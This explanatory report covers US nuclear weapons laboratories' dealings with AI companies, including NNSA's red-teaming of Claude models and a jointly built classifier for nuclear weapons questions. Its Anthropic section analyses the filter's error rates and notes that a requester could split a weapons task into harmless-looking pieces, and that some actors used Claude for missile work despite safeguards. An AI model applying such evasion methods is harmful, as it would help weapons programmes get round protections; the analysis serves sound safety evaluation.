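# Frontier AI Companies in the US National Laboratories and Nuclear Weapons Complex

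## The weapons laboratories, their secrecy rules and the AI companies

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three national laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. Since 2024, companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have tested those models with the federal nuclear security agency and supplied them to laboratory scientists. In one case, a company installed a model on a classified supercomputer that weapons researchers use. The laboratories have very large computers, decades of experimental data, and staff who are legally permitted to know how nuclear weapons work. Without that knowledge, it is hard to judge whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. What each arrangement permits depends on who runs the laboratory, what its staff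 may legally share, and who owns the computer the model runs on.

### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, most of which mainly do open research in fields such as particle physics, materials and energy. The three weapons laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that Congress created in 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024), the Department of Defense operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines and states what it needs from a warhead, while NNSA oversees the design, production and upkeep of the warheads. NNSA also works to keep nuclear weapons away from other states and terrorists, and it supplies reactors to the Navy. For fiscal year 2027 it asked Congress for $32.8 billion, including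 $27.4 billion for weapons and $2.4 billion for nonproliferation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). AI companies have dealt with both the weapons and nonproliferation sides of the agency, and judging by these sums, the weapons side is the larger potential customer.

Los Alamos, founded in 1943, and Livermore, founded in 1952, design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. This part consists of a primary and a secondary inside a common case. In the primary, high explosives surround a plutonium core called a pit. Los Alamos also manufactures pits. Sandia designs the non-nuclear components that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and fits the complete weapon to the missile or aircraft. In 2022 about 11,300 people worked on the weapons mission at Los Alamos, 7,700 at Livermore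 and 14,100 at Sandia.

Almost none of the people who work at the laboratories are government employees. NNSA has around 2,000 federal staff, a number Congress caps, while more than 57,000 people work across its eight sites, nearly all of them for contractors. Under a management and operating contract, the government owns the site and sets the goals, and a private organisation hires the workforce and runs the site. NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* traces the model to the Manhattan Project, when the Army Corps of Engineers used contracts to attract scientists it would have struggled to hire directly. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories work this way. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2021), lists as government-operated.

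Triad National Security, a company formed by Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California and Texas A&M University, runs Los Alamos. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. Livermore's operator brings together Bechtel, the University of California, BWX Technologies and Amentum (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Sandia's contract ends in April 2027 and Los Alamos's in October 2028. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists September 2026 as the end of Livermore's contract, but NNSA gives September 2031 and states that it has formally extended the contract, so the later date is more likely.

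NNSA grades its contractors every year against a published plan and ties part of their fee to the result. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) does this for Triad, which runs Los Alamos. When an AI company announces a partnership "with Los Alamos", the other party may be Triad, NNSA or DOE. The difference matters because Triad can buy software but cannot decide for itself which nuclear information is secret.

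Much of the weapons laboratories' work is called stockpile stewardship, which means keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable through simulation and experiment, without nuclear explosive tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, after 1,054 explosions. Since then, scientists have studied how plutonium and other materials age, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and used the measurements in computer models of warheads. A supercomputing programme in the 1990s made this shift possible. Stewardship is now only part of the work. NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once, and the Congressional Research Service describes a new subprogramme for designing and prototyping weapons concepts. An AI model described as helping with "stewardship" could therefore be helping to assess a 40-year-old warhead or to design its successor.

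### Restricted Data, clearances and need-to-know

Officials classify most American secrets as National Security Information under an executive order. An authorized official decides that releasing a piece of information would damage national security and marks the document accordingly. For nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead defines a subject area, and any information within it counts as secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it.

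The legal name for such information is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data concerning three things:

- the design, manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Data that the government has declassified or moved to another category falls outside the definition.

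Read literally, that would cover the physics of every civilian power station. In practice the regulation lists areas that officials presume to be open, such as basic science, most civilian reactor technology, and the date, place and approximate yield of US nuclear tests. It also lists areas they presume to be secret: detailed weapon designs (including those of retired weapons), vulnerabilities to sabotage, and the critical steps in making nuclear material. One research topic can include both kinds of information, and a scientist can move closer to the secret kind by changing the pressure in a calculation. Most physical and chemical properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are presumed open, but properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumed secret if they are useful mainly for weapons work.

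New information that fits the definition stays classified until DOE's Director of Classification rules on it. The director weighs, among other things, how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and how publication would benefit the public. The director may not classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. Officials also may not use the category to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Outsiders have little means of checking that officials respect these limits, because they cannot see the information.

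The Act also covers information that the government had no part in creating. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such information as Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. DOE must then announce in the Federal Register that a determination exists, without giving its details. If an AI company's model worked out something important about weapon design, DOE could therefore classify the output. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime for anyone who holds such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", to pass it on with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that it will be used to do so.

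Restricted Data remains classified even if it appears in a newspaper or on a website, and people with access to the classified information must not confirm whether the published version is accurate. Language models learn largely from published text, so some of what they repeat about nuclear weapons may be right, wrong or still classified, and the people best able to judge this are not allowed to do so in public.

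Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. It is information about the military use of nuclear weapons that the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Defense have jointly moved out of the Restricted Data category so that the armed forces can handle it more like other military secrets. *Understanding Classification*, a brochure for DOE staff, gives stockpile numbers, yields and storage sites as examples.

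To see Restricted Data, a person needs a suitable clearance and a need-to-know. DOE grants its own clearances, called Q and, at the lower level, L. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates the applicant and DOE then decides, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers. A Q clearance makes its holder eligible for the most sensitive Restricted Data. Need-to-know means that the person requires the specific information for an official task, so a Livermore designer with a Q clearance cannot browse Los Alamos's work at will. This rule is harder to apply to a model that has processed many documents and answers questions from many people than to a person asking for a document.

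Company employees can also hold security clearances. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that its researchers with clearances would advise on AI safety in the laboratories' nuclear security work. It did not say how many researchers this involved or what type of clearance they held.

### Reaching a model and holding a copy

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The models discussed here are mainly language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called its weights. To answer a question, a computer combines the weights with the user's text and calculates the reply piece by piece. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without the company's help or train it further, for instance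 to make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. Companies that sell access to their models therefore guard the weights closely.

Most customers use a model without holding a copy of it, by sending questions over the internet to servers that the company or a cloud provider operates. The company can therefore run separate filters over the traffic, replace the model with a newer one and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Depending on the contract, it may also keep and read the questions. This is often acceptable for a laboratory scientist's unclassified work, but not for work involving Restricted Data, because the question itself may be secret. That work has to stay on a classified network, which is a government network approved for secret information and separate from the public internet.

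A laboratory can avoid sending its data to an AI company by running the model on its own computers. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that all three weapons laboratories share, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that the o3 model was running there on a classified network. Running a local copy keeps the laboratory's questions on site, but the company loses most of its usual controls. It cannot monitor the traffic from its own offices or switch the model off remotely. The filters that normally run beside the model on company servers are absent unless someone installs them. Updates have to pass through the laboratory's security procedures, so the copy can fall behind the public version. The laboratory also has to protect the model file, which a foreign intelligence service or a rival company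 would very much want.

An intermediate option is for a cloud provider to build data centres that serve only classified networks, so that users reach the model "through the cloud" but nothing crosses the public internet. The word "cloud" in an announcement is therefore little guide to security unless the reader also knows which network the servers are on and who has access to them.

### What the agreements bind the parties to

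Companies and government offices tend to call all of these arrangements "partnerships," a term that doesn't specify what either side has promised. Four legal forms are common.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a statement of intent to cooperate. It usually contains no payment or delivery terms, and either side can withdraw with little consequence. An MOU shows that senior people wanted to work together, but it is weak evidence that any work took place.

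A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract for joint research under federal technology-transfer law. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and computer time, but it cannot pay the company. The company can contribute money, people and software. A statement of work lists the tasks each party commits to, though neither guarantees that the research will succeed. The parties also agree in advance who will own any inventions and how long the results may stay confidential.

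Under a commercial licence, the laboratory or the contractor that runs it pays for a product. The company must supply the service it has described, and users must follow the company's terms. Those terms matter more than usual at a weapons laboratory because AI companies' standard policies often forbid using their models to develop weapons. Either the laboratory does not use the product for such work, or the company writes an exception.

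Donated credits let a laboratory use a company's product for free, usually up to a fixed value or date. The company bears the cost and gains users and feedback. The laboratory has few obligations beyond following the usage terms, but it has no guarantee of access after the credits run out, and by then its scientists may have built their work around the product.

The Congressional Research Service reports that a House bill for fiscal year 2027 would also let NNSA use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most federal procurement rules. The corresponding Senate bill had no such provision as of July 2026. That month, Jamison (2026) reported in *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission* that the NNSA administrator had called for faster AI purchases. In August, DOE revised its rules for running the laboratories to streamline oversight, according to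 *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026).

The public can also learn more about some agreements than others. NNSA posts its basic contract with Triad, and many of the later changes, on its *Los Alamos National Laboratory* page. OpenAI announced its arrangement with the laboratories as "an agreement" without giving its legal form, price or duration. The company also promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, but did not say in the announcement whether the agreement requires this review or OpenAI only intended it.

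### The seven cases

| Date | Case | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2005 | Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative | Weapons laboratories and computer makers develop supercomputers for simulating nuclear weapons |
| From 2024 | Anthropic and NNSA | Tests of AI models for nuclear risk, and a jointly built filter for nuclear weapons questions |
| 2024–2026 | Commercial chatbots | AI companies supply their products to laboratory scientists |
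| January–August 2025 | OpenAI's o3 on Venado | A frontier model goes onto a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos |
| From November 2025 | Genesis Mission | DOE sets out to join laboratory supercomputers, scientific data and AI in one system |
| 2020s | Aires Tide and related work | Machine learning in nuclear weapons work |
| From 2025 | Classified weapons data | Rules on who may see the data, and whether frontier models may learn from it |

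## The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, 1995–2005

The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) was a DOE programme that paid computer companies to build machines far faster than any then on sale, so that the weapons laboratories could simulate nuclear explosions instead of setting them off. It cost more than $5 billion in its first ten years. It is the nearest precedent for the laboratories' dealings with AI companies, because the weapons programme also depended then on technology that private firms were developing largely for other customers.

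### From testing to simulation

Before 1992, a nuclear test usually settled whether a weapon worked. Designers used computers to plan tests and interpret the results, but their programs were simple. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), an audit of ASCI by the investigative arm of Congress, explains why they were good enough. The main parts of a weapon were highly symmetrical, so a one- or two-dimensional model represented them fairly well. Tests resolved the remaining doubts, and new designs replaced old ones before the old ones reached the end of their design life. The programs also contained numbers that designers had adjusted until the programs' results matched particular tests.

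This approach fails for an ageing weapon that nobody is allowed to explode. Ageing can damage a weapon asymmetrically, so simulations must be three-dimensional, and numbers fitted to a new weapon may be wrong for an old one. In August 1995 President Clinton nevertheless backed a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. He cited assurances from the Secretary of Energy and the laboratory directors that they could maintain the stockpile without tests, though they were relying heavily on simulations that did not yet exist.

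How much computing this would take was the subject of a short calculation in 1994 by two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan. Larzelere (2009), in *Delivering Insight*, reproduces it. Larzelere was an ASCI official and Livermore commissioned the book, so its dates and figures deserve more trust than its praise. The calculation concerned boost, the stage at which fusion of hydrogen gas inside the primary increases the force of the explosion:

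- A two-dimensional simulation of boost took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the time.
- Moving to three dimensions multiplied the work by 1,000, to 500,000 hours.
- Replacing the fitted numbers with fuller physics multiplied it by about 100 again, to 50 million hours.
- Designers wanted an answer within about 100 hours, so they needed the equivalent of 500,000 Crays.
- Each Cray could do at most 333 million operations a second, which gives a total of about 167 trillion.

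These were rough estimates. Christensen and McMillan expected better algorithms to lower the figure and new physics to raise it. ASCI settled on a goal of 100 trillion operations a second, or 100 teraflops. Livermore's best computer at the time managed 0.0137 teraflops, so reaching the goal required a more than seven-thousandfold improvement. At the industry's usual rule of thumb, a doubling in speed every 18 months, computers would have improved only about a hundredfold in ten years.

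ASCI had a ten-year limit because its managers expected the last designers with test experience to start retiring around 2005. The managers wanted those designers to compare the new simulations with the old test records before retiring.

### The machines and the bargain with industry

A weapons simulation divides the weapon into up to billions of points and calculates how material and energy move between neighbouring points in tiny steps of time. A parallel computer shares the points among thousands of processors. Each processor must wait for results from others, and one faulty part can stop the whole run. In 1995 many computer scientists doubted that anyone could make thousands of processors work together on one problem.

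Gil Weigand, ASCI's first director, decided in January 1995 to buy such a machine anyway, before the programme had a budget. DOE started the purchase with $15 million from a fund for technology that would benefit both the weapons programme and American industry. Intel built ASCI Red from 9,216 processors of a type it also sold for desktop computers, and in December 1996 it became the first computer to pass one teraflop. The table below lists the main machines that followed, with figures from Larzelere. Peak speed is a theoretical maximum. The last column gives the speed on Linpack, a standard test in which the computer solves a very large set of equations.

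| Machine | Builder | Laboratory | Installed | Peak (teraflops) | Linpack (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Intel | Sandia | 1997 | 3.2 (1.8 before a 1999 upgrade) | 2.4 |
| Blue Mountain | Silicon Graphics | Los Alamos | 1998 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Blue Pacific | IBM | Livermore | 1999 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| White | IBM | Livermore | 2000 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Q | Compaq, later HP | Los Alamos | 2002 | 20.5 | 13.9 |
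| Purple | IBM | Livermore | 2005 | 92.8 | 75.8 |
| BlueGene/L | IBM | Livermore | 2005 | 367.0 | 280.6 |

The schedule slipped less than one might expect, though some machines fell short of their advertised speed. Los Alamos had planned a 30-teraflop computer for fiscal year 2001 and received the 20.5-teraflop Q in 2002. Officials described Purple as a 100-teraflop machine, but its peak was 92.8. BlueGene/L far exceeded 100 teraflops with a different design that used 131,072 slow, cheap processors. Early users used it to study materials.

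Computer manufacturers needed persuading to take part in ASCI. The federal government had been the main customer for the fastest computers, and its spending was falling after the Cold War. Of the nine manufacturers that attended an ASCI workshop in September 1994, four had gone bankrupt or left the supercomputer business within a year. Vic Reis, who ran DOE's weapons programmes, thought firms were struggling partly because they had designed products for the government that few others wanted.

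ASCI therefore offered to pay companies for development ahead of the market if they built the giant machines from units they could also sell to ordinary customers. Blue Mountain, for instance, consisted of 48 commercial Silicon Graphics computers linked together. With ASCI support, IBM developed a very high-resolution screen for viewing simulation results, which it later sold as the T220. The government and the companies also shared risk through their contracts. The tender for the two Blue machines combined fixed requirements with looser targets, and Livermore's contracts with IBM committed both sides to renegotiate the work and the price if IBM could not deliver what it had promised.

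Intel left the supercomputer business soon after delivering Red, having realised that it was competing with the companies that bought its processors. IBM's fastest machine ranked 54th in the world in November 1994, but ten years of ASCI contracts helped the company reach first place. DOE later made similar deals. It paid vendors to speed up the technology behind its present generation of supercomputers, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

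DOE expected to spend $5.2 billion on the initiative in fiscal years 1996–2004. GAO counted $3.9 billion of this for software and supporting technology, such as storage and networks, and only $776 million for the computers themselves. Most of the rest was for buildings and universities.

### The university alliances

The laboratories could not publish their weapons simulations, so outside scientists could not look for mistakes in them. ASCI's answer was to pay universities to solve unclassified problems of similar difficulty and publish the results. In July 1997 DOE chose five centres, each of which was to receive about $4 million to $5 million a year for at least five years, along with time on ASCI computers:

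- Stanford simulated gas turbine engines.
- The California Institute of Technology studied how materials respond to shock waves.
- The University of Chicago modelled thermonuclear explosions on stars.
- The University of Utah simulated explosives in accidental fires.
- The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated solid-fuel rockets.

Like weapons designers, all five had to deal with processes that unfold at very different scales of size and time. By Larzelere's account, all five had working large-scale simulations by 2005. Budget pressure ended funding early for thirteen smaller projects. Weigand also hoped the alliances would train future laboratory staff and help build "a broad consensus" that simulation was an acceptable basis for confidence in the stockpile.

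The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that also works on nuclear weapons, criticised the arrangement in its 1998 report *Explosive Alliances*. *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?* (Paine and McKinzie 1998), by two of its staff, examined the university work alongside fusion experiments and "virtual testing". The proliferation concern follows from the programme's own reasoning. ASCI wanted the universities because their problems resembled weapons problems, and a published method for simulating a shock wave in metal is available to foreign weapons designers as well as to engineers.

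ASCI's case for the alliances started from the same resemblance. Its managers argued that open publication was the way to find errors, and they kept the subjects unclassified. That defence is reasonable, since a general code for shock waves lacks the dimensions, material data and test records that a weapons designer needs, but the methods may still have been useful to such a designer. It is not publicly known whether any foreign programme gained from them.

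### What the reviewers found

In 1999, GAO could not determine whether ASCI was on schedule, because DOE had not defined what would count as meeting most of its milestones. One milestone, "micro-aging", was due in 1997. Los Alamos officials had not heard of it and thought it was Sandia's job. Sandia officials said it was theirs and that they had met it, but could not say exactly what it had required. Half of Sandia's software projects were running late or had been delayed by changes in funding or plans. DOE had also announced a world speed record for Blue Mountain without mentioning that the test was much easier than the one in the contract, on which the speed would have been half as high.

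DOE's cost estimate for 1996–2001 had also risen, from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion in four years. Much of the increase came from DOE raising its planned growth in computing power from a thousandfold to 100,000-fold after Clinton's decision on the treaty. Some came from poor forecasting. DOE had expected the three laboratories to share one 3-teraflop computer, but secure long-distance links were not ready, so it bought two for almost $220 million. DOE accepted the criticism of its planning and promised clearer milestones and quarterly tracking. It refused to track costs project by project, arguing that its existing financial systems were adequate and that it needed flexibility in a fast-moving industry, but GAO was not convinced.

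A scientific review four years later was more favourable. NNSA had requested it from JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government. *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003) called the programme's tools "essential to stockpile stewardship" but found that they did not yet fully meet their objectives. The simulations needed finer detail, and scientists still did not understand turbulence and the mixing of materials well enough. Real weapons codes ran at between 0.5 and 15 percent of a machine's peak speed, which the reviewers considered normal for scientific computing. Demand for computer time was twice the supply. The reviewers recommended buying more machines for everyday work and reconsidering some Cold War requirements that used a lot of computer time.

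By then the laboratories had simulated the explosion of a primary in three dimensions (December 1999), then a secondary (April 2000) and a complete weapon (September 2002). These milestones showed that the codes could run, but not that their results were correct. One way to check a code is to run it on many past nuclear tests and see whether it matches them without a special adjustment for each. A code that needs a new adjustment every time cannot be relied on to predict a new result. ASCI had delivered the computers and the three-dimensional codes in about ten years, but Larzelere, who declares it a success, writes that in 2005 the work of validating results and correcting the physics was only beginning.

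The codes were always meant for design as well as for maintaining old weapons. GAO reported that DOE would use them to design and certify replacement parts and whole weapons systems. In 2005 Tom D'Agostino, who later ran NNSA, cited talk of a new "Reliable Replacement Warhead" without nuclear testing as evidence of how well stewardship had worked.

### How far the precedent carries over

The laboratories decided what an ASCI computer had to do. Sandia National Laboratories' *Architectural requirements for the Red Storm computing system* describes how Sandia drew on more than a decade of experience with similar machines to specify Red Storm, a Cray computer installed in 2005. The laboratories also wrote the weapons codes. If a simulation gave a strange answer, staff with clearances could go through the program and compare its output with test data. A frontier model, such as the one OpenAI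 supplied for Venado, arrives already trained on material the company selected, mostly for purposes unrelated to warheads. Laboratory staff can test the model, but they cannot trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code as they could with their own programs.

Unlike ASCI's computers, a language model may contain weapons knowledge, which any user might be able to extract. IBM could build Purple without learning how a warhead works, and an IBM machine sold to a bank contained no such knowledge. The question Paine and McKinzie raised about university research therefore applies more directly to AI models than it did to ASCI's hardware.

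DOE has less commercial influence now than in 1995, when it was offering large contracts to an industry short of customers. AI companies sell to businesses and the general public, and a few laboratory licences are unlikely to change how they train their models. NNSA can instead offer them expertise in nuclear weapons.

Some of ASCI's working habits do carry over. Livermore's Mark Seager advised being rigid about the programming model but flexible about the machine and the vendor, so that codes could move when a supplier left or fell behind. A laboratory using AI could likewise keep its data, software and tests in a form that works with more than one company's model. Blue Mountain's speed record is a good reason to judge models on the laboratory's own problems and to write those tests into the contract. Sandia did something like this with Red, requiring Intel to keep delivering hardware until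 the machine met its specifications. If ASCI's budget is any guide, buying the model will cost much less than the staff and software needed to make it useful.

ASCI's way of checking results will be harder to repeat. Its managers hurried because they still had designers who had seen their own predictions succeed or fail in nuclear tests, and few of those designers can still be working. Staff who check an AI model's contribution to a weapons calculation will mostly have to rely on archived test data, newer non-nuclear experiments, and ASCI's codes.

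## Anthropic and NNSA: testing models and filtering nuclear weapons questions

In April 2024 NNSA and Anthropic began testing whether the company's Claude models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 they announced a classifier that labels Claude conversations about nuclear matters as concerning or benign. Unlike the supply of Claude to laboratory scientists as a research tool, this work aimed to keep weapons knowledge from the public.

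### Why Anthropic could not do it alone

Suppose a chatbot gives a confident, detailed answer about the explosives around a plutonium pit. An employee of the company that built it can see that the subject is alarming but cannot check whether the answer is correct, because the reliable sources are Restricted Data. The answer may repeat an old mistake from a website, or it may contain a detail that the laboratories spent years working out.

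A weapons designer at Livermore might know at once, but is not allowed to tell the company. Even partial feedback is risky, because if an expert comments freely on nine of a model's answers and declines to discuss the tenth, the company learns something about the tenth. Company employees with clearances would face the same limit when talking to the uncleared colleagues who train the model.

The alternative is to take the model to the experts, who can question it on a classified system, judge the answers among themselves, and pass back only what they are allowed to share.

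### Testing Claude in a classified cloud

NNSA's staff "red-teamed" Claude, meaning they tried to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the work public in November 2024. The testers had started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the pilot programme was to run until February 2025 so that they could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic prepared the models for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

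Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke for the project, ran the agency's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work. That places the testing on the nonproliferation side of NNSA, which has more reason than the weapons side to worry about chatbots giving the public information about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, citing the sensitivity of the work. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public therefore does not know whether either model produced anything classified, or anything that would have helped someone build a bomb. The later decision to build a filter does not show that they did, since Anthropic and NNSA could have wanted one as a precaution. Both models are much less capable than the ones Anthropic has released since. The company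 wrote in August 2025 that NNSA was still evaluating its models, again without giving results.

### From a list of indicators to a filter

After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that a conversation may concern nuclear weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with the company. In a technical account, Anthropic describes how its staff turned the list into a classifier, which it compares to an email spam filter.

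Anthropic and NNSA could not show each other their best examples for testing the classifier, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against each prompt's correct label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

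This was a sensible way around the secrecy, but it probably made the test easier than real use would be. NNSA's guidance shaped both the filter and the prompts that tested it, so any kind of dangerous question the agency left out would probably be missing from both. Anthropic also does not say whether its final figures come from new prompts or from ones it already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures will somewhat overstate the classifier's performance.

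By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Real conversations were messier than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context allowed it to correctly identify these as harmless.

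The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a test the team had prepared for, but the prompts were deliberately concerning. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would have reason to split the task into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic has not published how often the classifier catches that, or its error rates on real traffic.

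### What 96 percent accuracy means

Anthropic's announcement reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing. The technical account gives the exact figure as 96.2 percent and reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. All its errors were therefore misses, about 1 in 19 concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first misreported these errors as harmless conversations that the classifier had labeled harmful, and later corrected the story.

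The three percentages fit together only if about 27 percent of the test prompts were benign. For a test of exactly 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts (about 219) | 208 | 11 |
| Benign prompts (about 81) | 0 | 81 |

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but almost none are in ordinary use. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a filter when the proportion of concerning prompts changes this much. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 percent on this test. If only 1 real conversation in 100,000 were concerning, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999 percent accurate.

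A more useful number is the share of flags that are real. The following calculation is an illustration, because Anthropic has not published the rates it would need. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning, that the classifier catches 95 percent of those, and that it wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Among 10 million conversations:

- 100 are concerning, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
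- 9,999,900 are benign, and the classifier flags about 99,999 of them.
- Of roughly 100,094 flags in total, 95 are real, or about 1 in 1,050.

The classifier raised no false alarms in testing, but that result only limits how high the true rate could be, and a rate of 1 percent is within the limit. If the classifier wrongly flags a proportion *p* of benign prompts, the chance that it flags none of *n* benign prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. With about 80 benign prompts, that is just under 4 percent. This limit assumes that the test prompts resembled ordinary conversations, and Anthropic found that real traffic was more complex.

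Under the same assumptions, half the flags would be real only if the false alarm rate were about 1 in 100,000. Even if the classifier raised no false alarms in testing, it would take more than 300,000 benign prompts to show a rate that low. That is too many labels for NNSA's experts to check by hand, so the evidence would have to come from real traffic.

The classifier can still be useful as a first filter, followed by a slower and more careful review. If the review cleared 99 percent of the false alarms in the illustration and kept every real case, about 1 in 12 of the remaining flags would be real, and people could look at those flags individually. Anthropic's experience with conversations about the Middle East suggests that its second step does help, though the company has not said how much. The accuracy required of the first filter also depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm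 that sends a conversation to review uses a little computing time and reduces the user's privacy somewhat, but one that blocked the answer would stop a nuclear engineering student from doing coursework.

### Whether the filter guards against a real danger

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the project's premise. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, told the magazine *Wired* that Anthropic's promise was security theatre. The institute repeats the argument on its site that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. If that is right, a reassuring result from NNSA's tests would also mean little, because a model with no secrets would pass even a poor test.

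Khlaaf's argument is strong against the simplest fear, that a chatbot will recite a classified design, but weaker against the risk that a model will gather scattered public facts or work something out by calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models good at mathematics, programming and science, and that some of this skill carries over to weapons problems. Anthropic made a similar point to *Wired*, saying that much of its safety work prepares for risks that future models may pose. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies better to the models that NNSA tested in 2024 than to those of 2026, which can do far more scientific reasoning.

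Secrecy rules may also limit the filter. NNSA could give Anthropic only indicators it was permitted to share, so it may have had to leave out innocent-looking questions that matter for highly classified reasons. If so, the filter is likely to be best at recognising questions that an informed outsider would also find suspicious.

Khlaaf also questioned whether private companies should have access to such sensitive information. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a broader version of this concern. When sensitive data moves among more organisations, some with weaker security than others, attackers have more places to look. The project's design greatly reduces what Anthropic could leak, because NNSA tested Claude in a secure environment and shared a list it had written for the purpose. But an adversary could still use the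 list to learn which questions to avoid, and the risk grows with every company that receives a copy.

*Wired* also reported doubts about whether a chatbot adds anything to a state's bomb programme. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, long before chatbots could have helped. A design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Experts consulted for the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) considered access to such material, rather than knowledge, the main obstacle for a malicious actor.

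Allison and Herzog take the opposite view of where AI might matter. Much of what a weapons programme needs is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experienced people have and manuals leave out. Allison and Herzog think language models may give less experienced staff some of this knowledge, both for designing weapons and for producing the material. They acknowledge sceptics such as Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they have with earlier equipment. They reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it.

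Allison and Herzog give proliferators' ability to hide a programme a score of 20 and everyone else's ability to detect it a score of 50, then simulate how the gap might change. They chose the starting scores to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead, and they present the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. The model cannot settle whether a chatbot would make a difference. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, covers an Anthropic report on people who used Claude for missile work despite its safeguards. These cases involve missiles rather than warheads, but they are some evidence that weapons programmes want help from commercial chatbots.

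Even so, a filter on Claude is unlikely to stop a government, which can use another company's product or run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Individuals and small groups are more likely to depend on a commercial chatbot, but they are also the least likely to obtain the nuclear material. On present evidence, the filter looks like a low-effort precaution against an unlikely event. It may be worth having for that reason, especially if flagged conversations give early warning of someone's intentions.

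### Whether other companies adopted it

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company hoped other developers would build similar safeguards with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could do so easily.

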